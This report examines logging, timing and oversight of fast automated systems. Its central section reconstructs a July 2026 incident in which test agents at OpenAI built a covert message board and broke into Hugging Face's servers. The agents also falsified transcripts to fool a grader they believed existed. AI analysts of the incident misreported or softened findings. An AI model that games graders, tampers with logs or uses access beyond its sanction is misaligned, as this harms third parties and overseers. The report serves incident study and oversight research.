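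Suppose two agents are booking rental cars and only one car is left. Agent A sees that the car is free at 0 milliseconds and books it at 3 milliseconds. Agent B checks at 2 milliseconds, finds the car still free and books it at 5, so two customers now have the same car.

An engineer who suspects agent B makes it write a log entry before each check. Writing the entry takes 4 milliseconds, so B now checks at 6 milliseconds, finds the car taken and stops. The double booking no longer happens, so the new log doesn't show it. When the engineer removes the logging, the fault returns.

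Recording can also make a fault more common. If both agents write their entries between checking and booking, A books the car 7 milliseconds after checking instead of 3. B will cause a double booking if it checks at any time during that longer gap.

Engineers can test for the effect by comparing how often the failure occurs with logging on and off. They need a way to detect the failure without the log, such as counting double bookings at the end of the day. If the rates differ, they can leave logging on permanently, so that the system in use is the one they tested. Alternatively, they can record the messages from a separate device on the network, which adds little or no delay to the programs.

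Some car recorders share a processor with the airbags, which raises a similar concern. When NHTSA settled on five seconds of data in 2006, after proposing eight, it wanted to avoid overloading the processor. In its 2024 rule, NHTSA stressed that the longer recordings must not impair the airbags.

Ordinary logging probably has little effect on a single AI agent, because it adds only a few milliseconds and a model often takes seconds to produce its next output. Logging is more likely to change the outcome when many agents compete for the same files or accounts, since a few milliseconds can decide which agent gets there first. To replay the event, engineers must also save data such as the model's settings and the replies from its tools, which adds to the delay.

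### Where failures begin in agent transcripts

In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of SWE-agent, which tries to fix reported software bugs. They counted a run as a failure if the agent did not complete its task, so most of these failures presumably did no harm.

The researchers reduced each message in a transcript to a type of step, such as searching or editing, and built a map of which types follow which. They then calculated each run's "replay fitness", the share of its steps that fit the map. To find out whether failures developed gradually, they looked for runs in which it declined step by step. They found almost none and classified 1,292 of 1,329 failures, or 97 per cent, as sudden.

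This is weaker evidence of abrupt failure than it seems. On SWE-agent, runs averaged 99.9 per cent fitness, and across the study fitness alone predicted failure no better than chance. A measure that barely moves can't show a gradual decline, so nearly every failure would count as sudden however it developed.

Their results also suggest that trouble often begins early. Failing and successful runs first differed 8.7 per cent of the way through. In 56 per cent of the failures, the AI gave up after about 29 messages. In the other 44 per cent, it got stuck in repeated edits and the run lasted about 99 messages. The difference would therefore appear around the third message of a short run and the ninth of a long one.

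These positions are counted in messages. The study gives each message an author and contents but no time, so the results don't show how long an intervention window lasts. The ninth message would come after 45 seconds if each took 5 seconds, but after 0.9 seconds if each took a tenth of a second. The pace can also vary within a run, because reading a file may be almost instant while running a set of tests takes minutes.

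Two groups of runs can also differ early on without any single run showing a visible warning. Agents that entered certain states associated with failure returned to a successful path within two steps 95.7 per cent of the time. The researchers built a monitor that raised an alarm, on average, 32 per cent of the way through a run. It scored 0.904 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed failures and false alarms, but flagging every run would have scored 0.914, because 84.3 per cent of the runs failed. Given only the first quarter of each run, their method ranked a failing run above a successful one about 66 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

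### What the rules require

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help to identify risks and monitor the system's operation. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that supply or use these systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise.

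These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that came into force on 27 July moved the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and the later one for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. A coding agent that manages a rental company's database would probably not count as high-risk, so the logging duty might never have applied to the agent at PocketOS.

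Article 12 sets no sampling rate, clock accuracy or precision for timestamps. Its most detailed provision requires systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features to log the start and end of each use, but the Act does not specify how precisely. A supplier could argue that times to the nearest second are enough. An authority might reply that the Act requires traceability appropriate to the system's purpose, and that a system acting thousands of times a second needs finer records.

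Technical standards come closer to what an investigator needs. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that many software companies use to follow requests between programs, has voluntary conventions for recording model calls, tool calls and agents. Each entry has a start and end time in nanoseconds and can include a reference to the operation that led to it, which gives investigators much of the causal order that Lamport described. But the format does not require accurate clocks, and operators may keep only a sample of the requests.

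The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have also drafted a standard for AI logs, ISO/IEC 24970. The scope statement of the 2025 draft covers logging capabilities, requirements and an information model, but does not mention clock accuracy. None of these three sets of rules is known to set a limit on clock error like Europe's 100 microseconds for high-frequency traders, so a company can follow them and still be unable to tell which of two agents acted first.

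## Reconstructing the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack is the best-documented case of an AI failure that produced more activity than people could read. Hugging Face and OpenAI have each published a reconstruction, as has a team from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI.

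The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each task gives an agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag. Some tasks are probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and these 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

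OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but they all fetched software from the same internal store, and some discovered that they could leave messages for one another there. About 1,200 agents used the resulting message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the attackers ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

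Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags. But they believed that an automated grader would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained a flag the wrong way, so they looked for information about the grader, including at Hugging Face. METR understands that OpenAI ran no such check and that the calculated flags would have passed.

On 10 July at 09:41 UTC, an agent found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. At 04:38 the next morning, agents obtained internal data from Hugging Face's servers, and at 16:07 they ran their first command there. Within another 13 hours, they had administrator-level access to several groups of servers. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July.

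### How fast the board filled

In the three hours after the first message, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages, not counting files, or about one every nine seconds. At that rate, a person reading at Brysbaert's average speed could keep up with messages of up to 36 words. A typical request that METR reproduces contains about 33 words and codes, so one reader might just have kept pace at first if the messages had been ordinary prose, but they were not. The board's first message ended "NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA", by which the agent meant that its task looked impossible and it wanted suggestions.

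The pace then dropped to about four messages a minute for the next three hours, less than half the average for messages and files over the whole period.

Someone looking at the raw board would have seen far more, because the agents split each file into encoded fragments and posted each fragment separately. The investigators' counts for 7 to 13 July add up to about 1.1 million entries, or some 150 a minute. At least 87 per cent of the entries were fragments, and only about one in sixteen was a message that the investigators could sort by type.

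The agents sometimes gave one another very little time to object. One announced a risky plan, said it would go ahead unless another agent vetoed it, and waited about 40 seconds, but none replied in time.

The transcripts were much longer than the board. Many contained several million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Even if each of the roughly 1,300 transcripts had only a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, one person reading for 40 hours a week would need nearly 33 years to read them all.

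### Who noticed, and when

OpenAI's account shows that people at the company had seen agents using an earlier message board several weeks before, so volume does not fully explain why the attack lasted so long.

| Time (UTC) | What people noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Not stated |
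| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's responders to ExploitGym agents that are using a message board | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After the software store fails, responders find that someone has taken administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilds the store and resumes testing on 7 July |
| By 13 July | Hugging Face detects the intrusion | Hugging Face cuts off the agents and discloses the attack on 16 July |
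| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert reports unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI begins stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | The two companies connect their investigations |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The intervention-window formula helps separate missed warnings from failures to act. The window between the first message on the July board and the first loss of data from Hugging Face's servers was about 54 hours. OpenAI's next alert came more than ten days after that message, so *N* was far too long. On 27 June, however, responders had already found a message board and understood which test it came from, but they decided to let the test continue, so the failure was in *D*.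 More readers or a faster display would not have changed that decision.

Stopping the agents was slow too. Five and a half hours passed between the alert on 19 July and the first attempts to end the test. During that time, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from OpenAI's systems and took full control of one of its servers.

OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring of agents' written reasoning on its internal coding work, not on research tests. It therefore seems that nobody was reading the 70,000 messages as they arrived, so they probably didn't overwhelm an observer.

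OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach, which is plausible given a 54-hour window. But it made this judgement after studying the attack, and it gives no false-alarm rate. Under its new procedure, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. Staff must then pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

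Hugging Face noticed sooner, although it had no access to the board. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an AI system that sorts security alerts detected the intrusion by connecting several signals. The disclosure doesn't give the time of the first alert, so we can't calculate how long detection took. Much of the attack happened over a weekend, and the company has since arranged for serious alerts to reach someone within minutes on any day of the week.

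The attack shrank before Hugging Face shut the agents out. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many agents stopped at once, including all eleven that METR identified as the main coordinators. The investigators suspect that some outside process ended them, but they do not know which. The fall in activity is therefore not reliable evidence that anyone's response worked.

Neither company identified the other's part in the incident on its own. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials that Hugging Face had already revoked. OpenAI later reported that Hugging Face had also come across the address of OpenAI's software store during its own investigation.

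### How the investigators read the records

Three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They worked from a copy of the board and from the agents' transcripts, which included the agents' unedited written reasoning.

They had about 80 transcripts at first and later about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, they took 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and the search found the agents behind only three of these. OpenAI searched more carefully and found the agents behind six, so the first search had missed at least half of those it could have found. After a larger check, OpenAI estimated that the 285 transcripts contained about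 30 per cent of the relevant activity.

For the third visit, OpenAI searched for every ExploitGym run that mentioned the board's address and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. This time an AI agent traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that posted them, and six more to a probable author. The investigators concluded that they had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. Since the estimate is based on 100 messages, the true share could reasonably be anywhere from 86 to 97 per cent.

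Some activity is missing because an agent's test environment reset itself, returning the agent to an earlier state and erasing its recent record. Other transcripts end too early. One agent apparently posted a message two hours after its transcript stops. Agents also communicated through channels other than the main board, although OpenAI estimates that the board held at least 95 per cent of the messages they passed through the software store.

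By the time OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator control of the store and could have changed or deleted messages. The investigators think this unlikely because they saw agents try to delete messages but never succeed, but they had no transcripts from the last few days before the copy.

The transcripts included rough start and end times but no times for individual actions. To estimate when each action happened, the investigators looked for moments when an agent had learned the real time, for example by checking the date on its computer. They then evenly spaced the messages that fell between two such moments.

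Suppose an agent sees that it is 14:00 at message 100 and 14:30 at message 160. The method would place message 120 at 14:10. But if a slow test run took 20 of those minutes just after message 100, message 120 came at about 14:23. The investigators compared their estimates with known times, including exact times for 20 actions that OpenAI had retrieved, and found them quite accurate in most cases. The estimates can show which hour an agent joined the attack, but not which of two agents acted first when their actions were seconds apart.

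The investigators used simple text-matching rules to sort the board's messages into types such as questions, results and fragments of files. They had GPT-5.6 Sol go through the whole collection of transcripts twelve times, looking for a different kind of behaviour each time, such as attempts to deceive people, and scoring each example from 1 to 5 for importance. Other AI agents read the highest-scoring examples and a random selection of the rest, searched the surrounding transcripts and wrote reports. The investigators read selected passages themselves and checked what they could.

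This work used about $400,000 of computing credit, which OpenAI provided free. By the last visit, the investigators could process up to 400 million tokens a minute. At that rate, the 1,300 imagined transcripts that would take a person 33 years to read could be processed once in a little over three minutes. However, the AI analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, often hard to follow, and people had to read those instead.

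### What the AI analysts got wrong

One AI analyst left out a large amount of data while preparing an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

The AI analyst made a subtler error. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a harmful change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, but the analyst's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI analyst to check, it suggested that the first had perhaps overstated the problem, since other agents on the board had approved the change. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, so its summaries may make the agents look better-intentioned than they were, or their teamwork more impressive.

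GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5 per cent of the attackers. The investigators did not notice it lying to them, but they are not confident that they would have noticed if it had. Using another developer's model as a second reader would reduce the risk of missing a lie, although the two models might share some blind spots.

Safety filters can also make it difficult to find a model for this work. Hugging Face first tried commercial models for its analysis, but the providers' filters blocked the material because it contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines, and says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. OpenAI's investigators ran into similar filters, which the company then removed.

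An AI analyst's mistakes do less damage when it claims something happened, because a person can check the passage it cites. In one search, GPT-5.6 Sol reported ten cases in which agents had considered warning a human about the attack or other misconduct. Only three to six were real, and none of those agents warned anyone.

METR reports that agents rarely seemed to want to hide from people, as opposed to automated checks. This conclusion relies mostly on AI searches, and an early search for deception missed the falsified transcripts entirely. Readers can't check a claim that something did not happen against a specific passage. "Rarely" therefore describes how often the searches found signs of this motive, which may be less often than it occurred.

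The wording of a search can affect its results as much as its accuracy does. A strict search found that at least 20 per cent of agents were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier searches put the figure at around 50 per cent, but they used looser criteria and also counted some other ways of interfering with the grader. Testing a search on planted examples wouldn't resolve a disagreement about what it should count.

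### Falsified transcripts

Agents falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 per cent. They were trying to fool a grader they believed existed, and every case METR found was a small and obvious test.

The true number of falsifications is probably higher. The AI search missed several that the investigators knew about from other work, including one by the agent that had started the board. Skilful falsifications are also harder to find, so the investigators would have found mostly clumsy ones whether or not skilful ones existed. The investigators reply that agents would probably have progressed from small tests to undetectable tampering in stages, and that they found no intermediate stages. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on the same imperfect searches.

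Once some entries in a transcript are false, an investigator has to check it against records the agent could not change. The investigator can use the board to confirm that an agent posted a message, and Hugging Face's systems to confirm that someone ran a command there. An action that stayed inside the agent's own test environment may have no record other than the transcript.

The agents' written reasoning provides a partial check, which works only as long as agents write candidly. The investigators found no sign that agents had manipulated this reasoning to fool the grader, and agents discussed their falsifications openly in it.

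The falsifications weaken detailed claims about what a particular agent ran and when. They do not cast doubt on the main events, because Hugging Face found the intrusion independently.

OpenAI's report seems to contradict these findings, since it states that no attempt the company observed affected the logs shown to its graders or monitors. Yet OpenAI supplied the transcripts in which the investigators found false entries, and the investigators thought a grader checking the agents' methods would have used similar transcripts. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors use records other than these transcripts, or if OpenAI had not observed the cases that METR found. Neither report resolves the discrepancy, and METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

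### What each set of records could show

| Reconstruction | Main records | What they reveal | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Security alerts and about 17,600 recovered actions | What the attackers did and which credentials they took | Whose agents they were, and what the agents wrote to one another |
| OpenAI | System logs, transcripts and files the agents had stored | The order of events, often to the minute, and earlier warnings | Which intrusion the agents were responsible for, until Hugging Face supplied the link |
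| METR and Redwood | The message board and about 1,300 transcripts | How agents coordinated and why they joined | Most events before 7 July, and OpenAI's response |

Hugging Face reconstructed the attack partly from logs the agent had left in a separate environment for running code, according to the company's explanation quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The record therefore starts on 9 July, two days before Hugging Face's servers leaked any data, and covers some of the preparations. The agent was busiest on 11 July, when it took 7,677 actions, or about five a minute, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026).

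Hugging Face inferred from those actions that the attacker wanted to steal the test's solutions. METR, which could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that most wanted to learn how the grader worked. Its AI analysts examined 100 agents that had joined during the busiest hour and judged that about 60 per cent mainly wanted to understand the grader, while about 30 per cent mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Many agents mentioned both, and the investigators did not have time to check the classifications closely. The reasoning was still useful, because an agent looking for a solution and one looking for the grader's code could run exactly the same commands.

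The reconstructions agree closely on the times of the events they have in common. METR dates the discovery of the credentials to about 09:40, the first disclosure of data to about 04:40 and the first command to about 16:00. OpenAI gives 09:41, 04:38 and 16:07. The reconstructions are not wholly independent, because METR took some technical details of the attack from the two companies' timelines.

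OpenAI dates the first entry on the board to 16:01 on 8 July, while METR dates the first message to about 23:00, seven hours later. METR also reports that the agent behind that message had spent seven hours making test entries, so the two organizations may be timing different events. The intervention window is 61 hours if measured from OpenAI's start time and 54 hours if measured from METR's.

### The limits OpenAI set

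OpenAI decided what the outside investigators could examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the company asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. METR gives the official start as 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts it saw were from 7 July or later. The scope also excluded earlier message boards during training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the effectiveness of its safeguards and the quality of its response.

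Because of these limits, the investigators could not explain why OpenAI took so long to stop the agents, though they could explain in detail how the agents organised themselves. The evidence about the warnings in May, June and early July comes almost entirely from OpenAI. The investigators also could not rerun the main research model because OpenAI had deactivated it.

OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR says that, apart from the removals noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some decisions about editing and redactions, though it stands by its findings.

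The investigators also had little time, as the original plan allowed two days. After the first visit, they asked for a broader set of records but offered to continue without it, and OpenAI chose that option. It provided most of the records they wanted about two weeks later. If the inquiry had ended after the second visit, it would have relied on transcripts containing about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. The investigators did not learn until the third visit that agents had successfully falsified records.

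METR replies that early access was very valuable. OpenAI's staff were still investigating, answered questions and collected new data on request, and the company twice invited the team back when the team reported gaps. This is a good answer to the complaint about time, since staff might have been less available for a later, longer inquiry. It is a weaker defence of the narrow scope, because OpenAI could have invited the investigators just as early and also let them ask why its staff allowed the test to continue on 27 June.

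## Statistical studies of sub-second market failures

Financial markets have the longest record of failures at machine speed. Exchanges record the time and price of every trade because buyers and sellers have to settle afterwards, and researchers have counted thousands of sudden price swings produced by automated trading.

Most of the programs in this record follow simple rules and are not modern AI. For example, a program might offer to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher price, then cancel both offers when a related price moves. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012) argues that programs acting within a fraction of a second have to be simple because they have no time to use much past information. The programs leave no written reasoning, so researchers must infer what they were doing from their orders.

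### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

A flash crash is a sharp price fall and recovery within minutes or less, driven largely by automated trading. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell 900 points in under five minutes and regained most of the loss in the next fifteen, according to *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012).

The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the SEC and the CFTC, which regulates American futures markets. At 2:32 p.m. New York time that day, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures that follow the S&P 500 share index), worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

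When a program's rule is to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, its selling can lead to more selling. If 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program tries to sell 900 in the next. If fast traders then pass contracts among themselves and double the volume, it tries to sell 1,800, even though no new buyer has appeared.

By 2:45:28, the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Offers to buy had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the level at the start of the day. The exchange's computers then halted E-mini trading for five seconds, after which the price steadied and began to recover. Individual shares and funds took longer to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 per cent above or below those at 2:40.

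The E-mini's fall lasted over 13 minutes, so the fund's staff could have stopped their program if they had recognised what it was doing. Outsiders had the same time but less information, because the exchange publishes prices and quantities without identifying the traders.

Nanex, a market-data firm, disputed the official account. According to Golub and colleagues, Nanex blamed overloaded price feeds and found that the program made most of its sales after prices hit their low. The regulators' own figures are consistent with that finding, since 40,000 of the planned 75,000 contracts remained to be sold after the pause. But the 35,000 sold before the pause were still more than thirty times the buy orders left by then.

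### What account-level records changed

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined whether the fast traders had behaved differently during the crash. They used a record of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May that identified the accounts on both sides.

The researchers first looked for intermediaries, accounts that bought and sold all day but held little at any time. An intermediary had to trade at least 10 contracts on one of the three days before the crash, hold an average end-of-day position of no more than 5 per cent of its daily volume, and stray only slightly from that position during the day. The researchers called the 16 most active intermediaries high-frequency traders and the rest market makers. They sorted the accounts using the earlier days' trading, so behaviour during the crash could not affect an account's group.

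The high-frequency traders accounted for 34 per cent of volume on the days before the collapse, but they never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them, so they could not absorb a sale of 75,000. Their holdings moved with the price, second by second, in much the same way during the collapse as on the days before, but the relationship between the market makers' holdings and the price changed. Shortly before the pause, as the price dropped further, the high-frequency traders also sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier.

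A monitor trained to flag unusual behaviour might therefore have found little wrong with the fastest accounts. However, the fall lasted only 808 seconds, too short for the test to detect a small change. Kirilenko and colleagues also caution that prices and holdings influence each other, so the relationship between them does not show which caused the other.

The team's emphasis shifted as they revised the study. In the 2011 draft of *The Flash Crash*, they concluded that high-frequency traders had not triggered the crash but had made it worse. In the 2014 draft, they said these traders had contributed by demanding to trade immediately, ahead of others. The published abstract reports only that the traders' pattern of trading did not change. All three statements can be true, since traders can worsen a crash without changing how they trade.

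### 18,520 events in under 1.5 seconds

After the flash crash, Nanex searched its records for smaller versions and found many that lasted less than 1.5 seconds. Its founder, Eric Hunsader, then worked with the physicist Neil Johnson and others on the 2012 preprint, which a journal published in 2013 as *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*. They counted an ultrafast extreme event whenever a share met three conditions:

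- Its price moved at least ten times in one direction before moving back.
- The total change exceeded 0.8 per cent.
- The whole movement took less than 1.5 seconds.

Researchers found 18,520 sub-second market crashes and upward spikes between 2006 and 2011, or more than ten per trading day. About a dozen a day still occurred some years later, according to *The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash*.

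In the preprint, Johnson and colleagues mainly argue that these events change in kind once they become too fast for people. They tested whether event sizes followed a power law, in which each doubling of a size threshold divides the number of events above it by the same factor. For example, there might be 1,000 events larger than 1 per cent, 250 larger than 2 per cent and about 62 larger than 4 per cent.

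A power law fitted well when the researchers included only events that lasted longer than a second. The fit broke down as they added shorter events, at around 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 milliseconds for spikes. A chess grandmaster takes about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate, and most people need about a second to notice something and react. The researchers concluded that below these times, people can no longer take part and machines alone set the price. They suggested that crashes have the lower threshold because most traders own shares and respond to a fall as quickly as they can.

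To explain why machines alone would produce more extreme events, they used a model in which *N* traders choose strategies based on the last *m* price movements. The model has 2^(*m*+1) distinct strategies, and its behaviour depends on how many there are per trader:

*η* = 2^(*m*+1) / *N*

Fast programs have little time for memory, so *m* is small. If *m* is 3, there are 16 strategies. With 100 traders, *η*, the ratio of strategies to traders, is 0.16 and about six traders share each strategy, so they often buy or sell together. If *m* is 9, there are 1,024 strategies and traders seldom share one. Typical price swings grow in proportion to the number of traders, *N*, in the crowded market and to its square root in the uncrowded one, so ten times as many traders would make the swings ten times larger in the first case and about three times larger in the second. Johnson called these crowds of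 programs "cyber mobs" in the University of Miami's press release, *Researchers find sudden rise of global ecology of interacting robots* (2013).

The model shows that crowding could cause such events, but it is harder to establish whether it did because the price records do not include the traders' identities. Johnson and colleagues acknowledged that choosing between explanations might require that information, and other researchers have since tested the idea in laboratory markets. The reaction times are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a person can start an ultrafast event with one large order and need not react to anything while it lasts.

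### One large order or many fast programs

Golub and colleagues blame a gap in American trading rules. The same share trades on many exchanges, and a seller must not accept a lower price on one exchange while another displays a higher price. But the rule protects only the best price on each exchange. Traders with the right access can use an intermarket sweep order, which sells at the best prices on other exchanges and then at successively lower prices on a single exchange.

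Suppose buyers on exchange A want 100 shares at each cent from $10.00 down to $9.90. On exchange B, they want 100 at $10.00 and 5,000 at $9.99. A trader sends sweep orders to sell 100 shares on B and 1,100 on A. The order on A produces eleven trades, each a cent below the last, and the price there falls 1 per cent. The fall would meet Johnson's definition of an extreme event if it finished within 1.5 seconds, although a single trader caused it and buyers on B still wanted 5,000 shares at $9.99.

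The researchers examined 5,140 events from September to November 2008 and May 2010. They attributed 68 per cent to sweep orders and 5 per cent to a similar process in which the exchange itself passes orders on, leaving 28 per cent unclassified. In one case, Goldman Sachs shares fell 1.6 per cent in under 400 milliseconds over 58 trades, the last 57 of which were marked as sweep orders.

The sample used by Golub and colleagues makes up 27.75 per cent of the reported total. That total works out at almost exactly Johnson's 18,520, so the two teams were apparently explaining many of the same events. Johnson and colleagues had played down regulation as a cause because spikes were about as common as crashes, and a faulty rule about crashes should affect only falls. That argument does not work against Golub's explanation, because a large buy order can push prices up in the same way.

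The sweep-order mark shows how an order reached the exchange, but not who sent it or why. Several programs could have sent the orders behind the 57 marked trades in Goldman Sachs stock. Golub and colleagues suspect high-frequency traders because of the speed and because ordinary investors cannot send such orders.

Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, tested the two accounts against each other on 5,529 events from 2007 and 2008. They reasoned that a person could cause one big jump in the best available price, but only programs could cause a rapid series of small ones. A single jump moved the price by at least 0.5 per cent in 57 per cent of crashes and 60 per cent of spikes, and was enough to meet the 0.8 per cent threshold in 40 per cent of crashes and 45 per cent of spikes.

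Braun's records gave the order of the trades but timed them only to the nearest second, so the researchers spaced the trades evenly within each second, much as METR's investigators did with agents' messages. They also attributed every jump to a large order, although the best price can also jump because buyers withdraw. Golub and colleagues found that in 38 per cent of their events, traders had cancelled the best displayed offers before the public feed could show that they were gone.

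Later data from the same research group point to a shortage of buyers and sellers. In *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) studied 100 heavily traded shares, using times recorded to the millisecond in 2014 and to the nanosecond in 2021. The biggest price jumps tended to come with small trading volumes. The gap between the best buying and selling prices also widened, on average, before an event. This widening could be a first visible sign, but the researchers measured the warning period by the number of changes to the gap, not in seconds, so we don't know how much time it would leave to intervene.

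Researchers found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. Nearly half of the increase came from American Airlines shares on 28 January 2021, when 444 events occurred during a short squeeze, in which traders who had bet on a fall rushed to buy.

| Study | Period | Precision of times | Events | Favoured cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson and colleagues | 2006 to 2011 | Milliseconds | 18,520 | Crowds of fast programs |
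| Golub and colleagues | Four months of 2008 and 2010 | 25 milliseconds | 5,140 | Sweep orders and fragmented markets |
| Braun and colleagues | 2007 and 2008 | 1 second | 5,529 | Single large orders |
| Henrichs and colleagues | 2014 and 2021 | Milliseconds, then nanoseconds | 526 and 1,461 | Too few offers to buy or sell |

The last three explanations fit together. When there are few offers, one order can move the price a long way, and American rules let it do so on one exchange while better prices are available on another. Programs may have contributed by cancelling their offers, but these explanations don't require a crowd of programs to copy one another. Crowding could still explain some of the events that Golub could not classify. If an event is shorter than human reaction time, nobody could have stepped in while it lasted, but its speed does not show that machines caused it by reacting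 to one another.

Studies that can identify types of trader have mixed findings on who is to blame. The FCA, the British markets regulator, examined 18 months of sudden price moves in the shares of large British companies. It found that firms trading mainly for clients, some with technology like that of high-frequency traders, seemed to drive the moves. According to Barnes, in *FCA says HFT firms exacerbate and profit from flash crashes*, high-frequency traders also made the moves worse and profited from them.

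Findings can also depend on how an event is defined. Desagre, Laly and colleagues (2019) applied Nanex's definition to 74 American shares in *High-Frequency Traders and Flash Events* and called high-frequency traders' behaviour "ambiguous". Desagre, Laly and Petitjean (2025) used a new method to identify events in *Revisiting the trading activity of high-frequency trading firms around ultra-fast flash events*. They found no evidence that high-frequency traders start these events, but found that the traders make them worse. They warn regulators that the choice of method is critical.

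### Races that only the losers reveal

All these studies rely mainly on trades and displayed prices, which leave out failed attempts. For *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) obtained records of these attempts from the London Stock Exchange. They used a legal power to request nine weeks of messages from autumn 2015, covering the 350 largest British listed companies.

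Suppose a share's price rises elsewhere while someone in London is still offering it at the old price. One firm buys at that price. A second firm tries to buy 7 microseconds later and fails, and the seller's attempt to cancel the offer also arrives too late. Ordinary market data would show only the completed trade, so detecting the race between the three parties requires the messages they sent to the exchange.

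Among the 100 largest companies, each share had an average of 537 such races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. Races accounted for about 22 per cent of trading volume, and six firms won 82 per cent of them. The average prize was about £2, but the researchers estimate that races cost other traders about 0.005 per cent, or £5 on a £100,000 trade. They put the worldwide total at around $5 billion a year, though this extrapolates a long way from nine weeks of data on one exchange.

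The count depends on how close together in time two messages must be to qualify as a race. When the researchers allowed gaps of up to 3 milliseconds, the share of volume in races doubled to 44 per cent.

Races are a normal part of trading, so these figures do not measure failures. But AI agents competing for one account or file could race in the same way, and a log of only completed requests would not show the race.

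The London exchange timed each message at the outer edge of its system, before processing it. In about 4 per cent of races, the winner's message had arrived slightly after the first loser's, because small random delays inside the exchange reversed their order. Times recorded after processing would have hidden the reversal. Comparing the firms' own logs would not have helped either, because European rules allow fast traders' clocks to be off by up to 100 microseconds, which is at least ten times the usual winning margin.

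### When a real market changes speed

Running the same market at two speeds, with nothing else changed, would be a more direct test of the effect of speed, but real markets rarely change speed without changing in other ways.

The five-second halt in May 2010 is the briefest example. The exchange's computers paused trading to stop a cascade of automatic sell orders from moving the E-mini by more than 6 index points. Traders could still place and cancel orders, but nobody could trade until an auction set a new price. The E-mini then stopped falling, which suggests that even a few seconds gave buyers time to return. But the halt included an auction as well as a delay, and the price may already have been low enough to attract buyers. The halt also covered only the E-mini, and many individual shares kept falling afterward.

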